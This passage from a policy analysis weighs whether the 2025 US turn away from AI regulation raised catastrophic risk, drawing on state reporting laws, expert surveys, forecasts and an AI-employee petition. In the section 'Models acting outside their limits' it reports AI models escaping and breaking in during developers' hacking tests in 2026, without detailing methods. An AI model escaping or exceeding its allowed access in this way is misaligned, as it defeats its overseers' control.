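Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the state must begin issuing annual anonymised reports of these incidents by 1 January 2027. The reports will help track later changes, but they cannot show whether incidents became more common after January 2025, because the duty to report them began in January 2026.

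### Models acting outside their limits

The escapes and break-ins during developers' tests in 2026 are much closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the public databases. They are strong evidence that loss of control is a real danger, because until then a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that current models would do such things outside a contrived demonstration.

Escapes during hacking tests are weak evidence about the effect of the 2025 shift. Anyone who expected models to become much better at hacking should have expected some escapes, whoever was president. Under Biden, no federal rule in force or in draft limited such tests.

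The responses to these cases are more informative. If the turn had badly damaged oversight, officials would probably have learned of such cases late, from the press or the victims, and companies would have carried on as before. The record so far is mixed. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did pause some of its training. It would be useful to compare the delays between discovery and a report to the federal government across all cases, including those that never became public, but no public list of these delays exists.

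The state legislators who wrote the frontier laws did not think those laws were enough. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they urged the companies to agree on a common pace of development because such coordination was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their view weakens the claim that state law had filled the gap, though it doesn't show that the federal government had filled it before.

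### What experts think of the danger

The largest recent expert survey on AI risks found a great deal of concern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030, each rating only the kinds they knew about. After each round, they saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own.

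The survey, run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts considered a future in which governments and organisations carried on as they were, and another in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

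| Kind of risk | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as before | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

In the first future, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. These percentages cannot be added, because one disaster could fall under several of the risks. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is also low enough that a very expensive cyberattack could reach it without killing anyone.

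The difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of the turn. "Carrying on as before" meant the practices of late 2025, after the turn, and the better future included efforts by companies and by governments around the world. The description was deliberately brief, so the experts may have had quite different efforts in mind. Estimating the turn's effect from this difference requires guessing what share of those efforts another American president would have brought about, and the survey provides no evidence on that. A share of a fifth would mean the turn added about two percentage points to the first risk over five years, while a fiftieth would mean it added 0.2 points.

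The respondents may also have been more worried than most. The researchers invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues themselves caution that experts on a danger often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record do.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that 61% of the American national security professionals surveyed thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level at which they would stop pushing to maintain American leadership. Such professionals would be expected to value that leadership, so the result counts somewhat against the lowered-risk reading's argument about the lead over China. But the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, supported the survey, which closed before the loss-of-control incidents of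 2026.

### Forecasts from before and after January 2025

If the shift had greatly increased the danger, forecasts of catastrophe should have risen afterward. The nearest thing to a baseline is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, which included AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute used the same threshold in its 2026 survey, but asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress.

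| Forecasters | Year | Assumed progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | None specified | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 2022 | None specified | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | 2026 | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts | 2026 | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts of 2026 were not clearly more pessimistic than those of 2022, even when they assumed rapid progress; only their estimate for 2030 was higher. This is mildly reassuring, but different people answered different questions, and much besides American policy changed in those four years. The disagreement among forecasters is also much larger than any plausible effect of the turn. For 2030, the 2022 experts put the chance 35 times as high as the superforecasters did.

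The 2026 figures allow a rough estimate of how much policy could change the risk by changing the speed of AI progress. The risk by 2050 is four percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If the 2025 shift made rapid progress 5 percentage points more likely and slow progress 5 points less likely, it added about 0.2 points to the risk. This assumes that speed itself causes the difference. The experts' written reasons partly support that assumption, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

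Forecasters have also been bad at predicting AI progress, so their risk estimates deserve some suspicion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched one by April 2025. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that the best models would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Naam reads the benchmarks as showing that models were far beyond that level by September.

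An unexpected event can help tell the readings apart, as one forecast shows. The experts surveyed in 2026 gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its directive against Anthropic. The directive did not count because the models were already public, but by the end of the month OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

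Such a quick return of control seems more likely if the shift changed little than if it seriously weakened the government's will to act. Someone who started with even odds between the two readings, and would have given this return a 30% chance on the little-changed reading and 15% on the raised-risk reading, should now give the raised-risk reading 33%. But emergency restrictions may also be more likely in a world that has become more dangerous, and someone who thinks so should bring the two probabilities closer together.

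### Whether anyone asked about policy

None of these surveys asked how the 2025 change in American policy affected the chance of a catastrophe. Deregulation came up in the national security survey only because one respondent mentioned it in an open-ended answer.

The biology survey came closest. It asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and major economies legally required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

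On these estimates, safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk, so the delay to American screening looks more serious than the limited attention it gets in the AI debate suggests. But the safeguards in the question went well beyond Biden's policies on screening and open weights.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy had 1,171 signatories, and the blogger Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

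The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement by AI company employees asks only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause, and that the signatories disagree among themselves. This request is more limited than the usual version of the story, as in ABC11's headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

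The petition is good evidence that many people with inside knowledge considered the pace potentially dangerous. Their concern is more credible because limits on their own industry could cost them money, though established companies may also gain from rules that newcomers find harder to meet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem they hoped to solve, which is that a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors.

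The petition is much weaker evidence about the 2025 shift. The signatories blamed competition between companies and countries, not deregulation, and the tools they wanted had not existed under Biden either. A petition like this was likely on either reading once AI began to do much of the companies' research. Trump's reaction may be better evidence. Semafor reports that he suggested further controls on AI development after the petition and the OpenAI incident, which would be unexpected from a government unwilling to consider the subject.

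### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

The most direct approach is to compare how much American and foreign companies changed. Suppose American companies cut the time between finishing and releasing a model from 60 days to 40, while European and Chinese companies cut it from 50 to 38. The eight-day difference between the two cuts would be an estimate of the shift's effect, because subtracting the foreign change removes influences that all the companies shared, such as better automated tests.

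The estimate would be fragile because there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could account for the whole difference. Foreign companies may also have hurried to keep up with American ones. The AI Act's duties for frontier models began in Europe seven months after the shift, and if they lengthened testing there, the comparison would exaggerate the harm done in America.

State laws allow cleaner comparisons, but these measure what regulation achieves rather than what the 2025 shift removed. Researchers could check whether companies test or disclose more once they cross California's revenue threshold. However, too few companies are near the threshold for reliable statistics, and growing companies change in many other ways at the same time. From January 2027, New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents will apply alongside California's. If companies then also start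 reporting to California sooner, New York's law is improving oversight in California, and the federal retreat matters a little less.

The best comparison between countries is of the American and British testing centres, which have examined some of the same models. An independent reviewer with access to both centres' findings could compare how many serious weaknesses each found, how quickly developers fixed them, and whether the results changed after January 2025. The British centre has a much larger budget, so a change in the gap between their results after that date would be more informative than the size of the gap. The American centre would have to share its confidential findings with the reviewer.

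DNA screening is probably the easiest case to study, because the outcome is simple to observe. With official permission, researchers could send test orders to suppliers both now and after the full federal requirements begin in October 2027, and compare certified suppliers with the rest. If certified suppliers filled far fewer dangerous orders after the requirements began, that would suggest the delay had left a significant gap in screening. Some suppliers will tighten their screening early, though, so researchers who wait until 2027 would miss part of the improvement.

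A better survey would also help, and it would cost far less than most of these studies. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask half of a panel to estimate the risk by 2030 as things stand, and the other half to estimate it as if the 2023 order had stayed in force and the reporting rule had taken effect. Nobody could check the second estimate, so the institute could test whether the panel understands policy at all by adding questions whose answers can be checked later, such as how many DNA suppliers will screen every order by 2029 if Congress makes screening compulsory, and how many if it does not.
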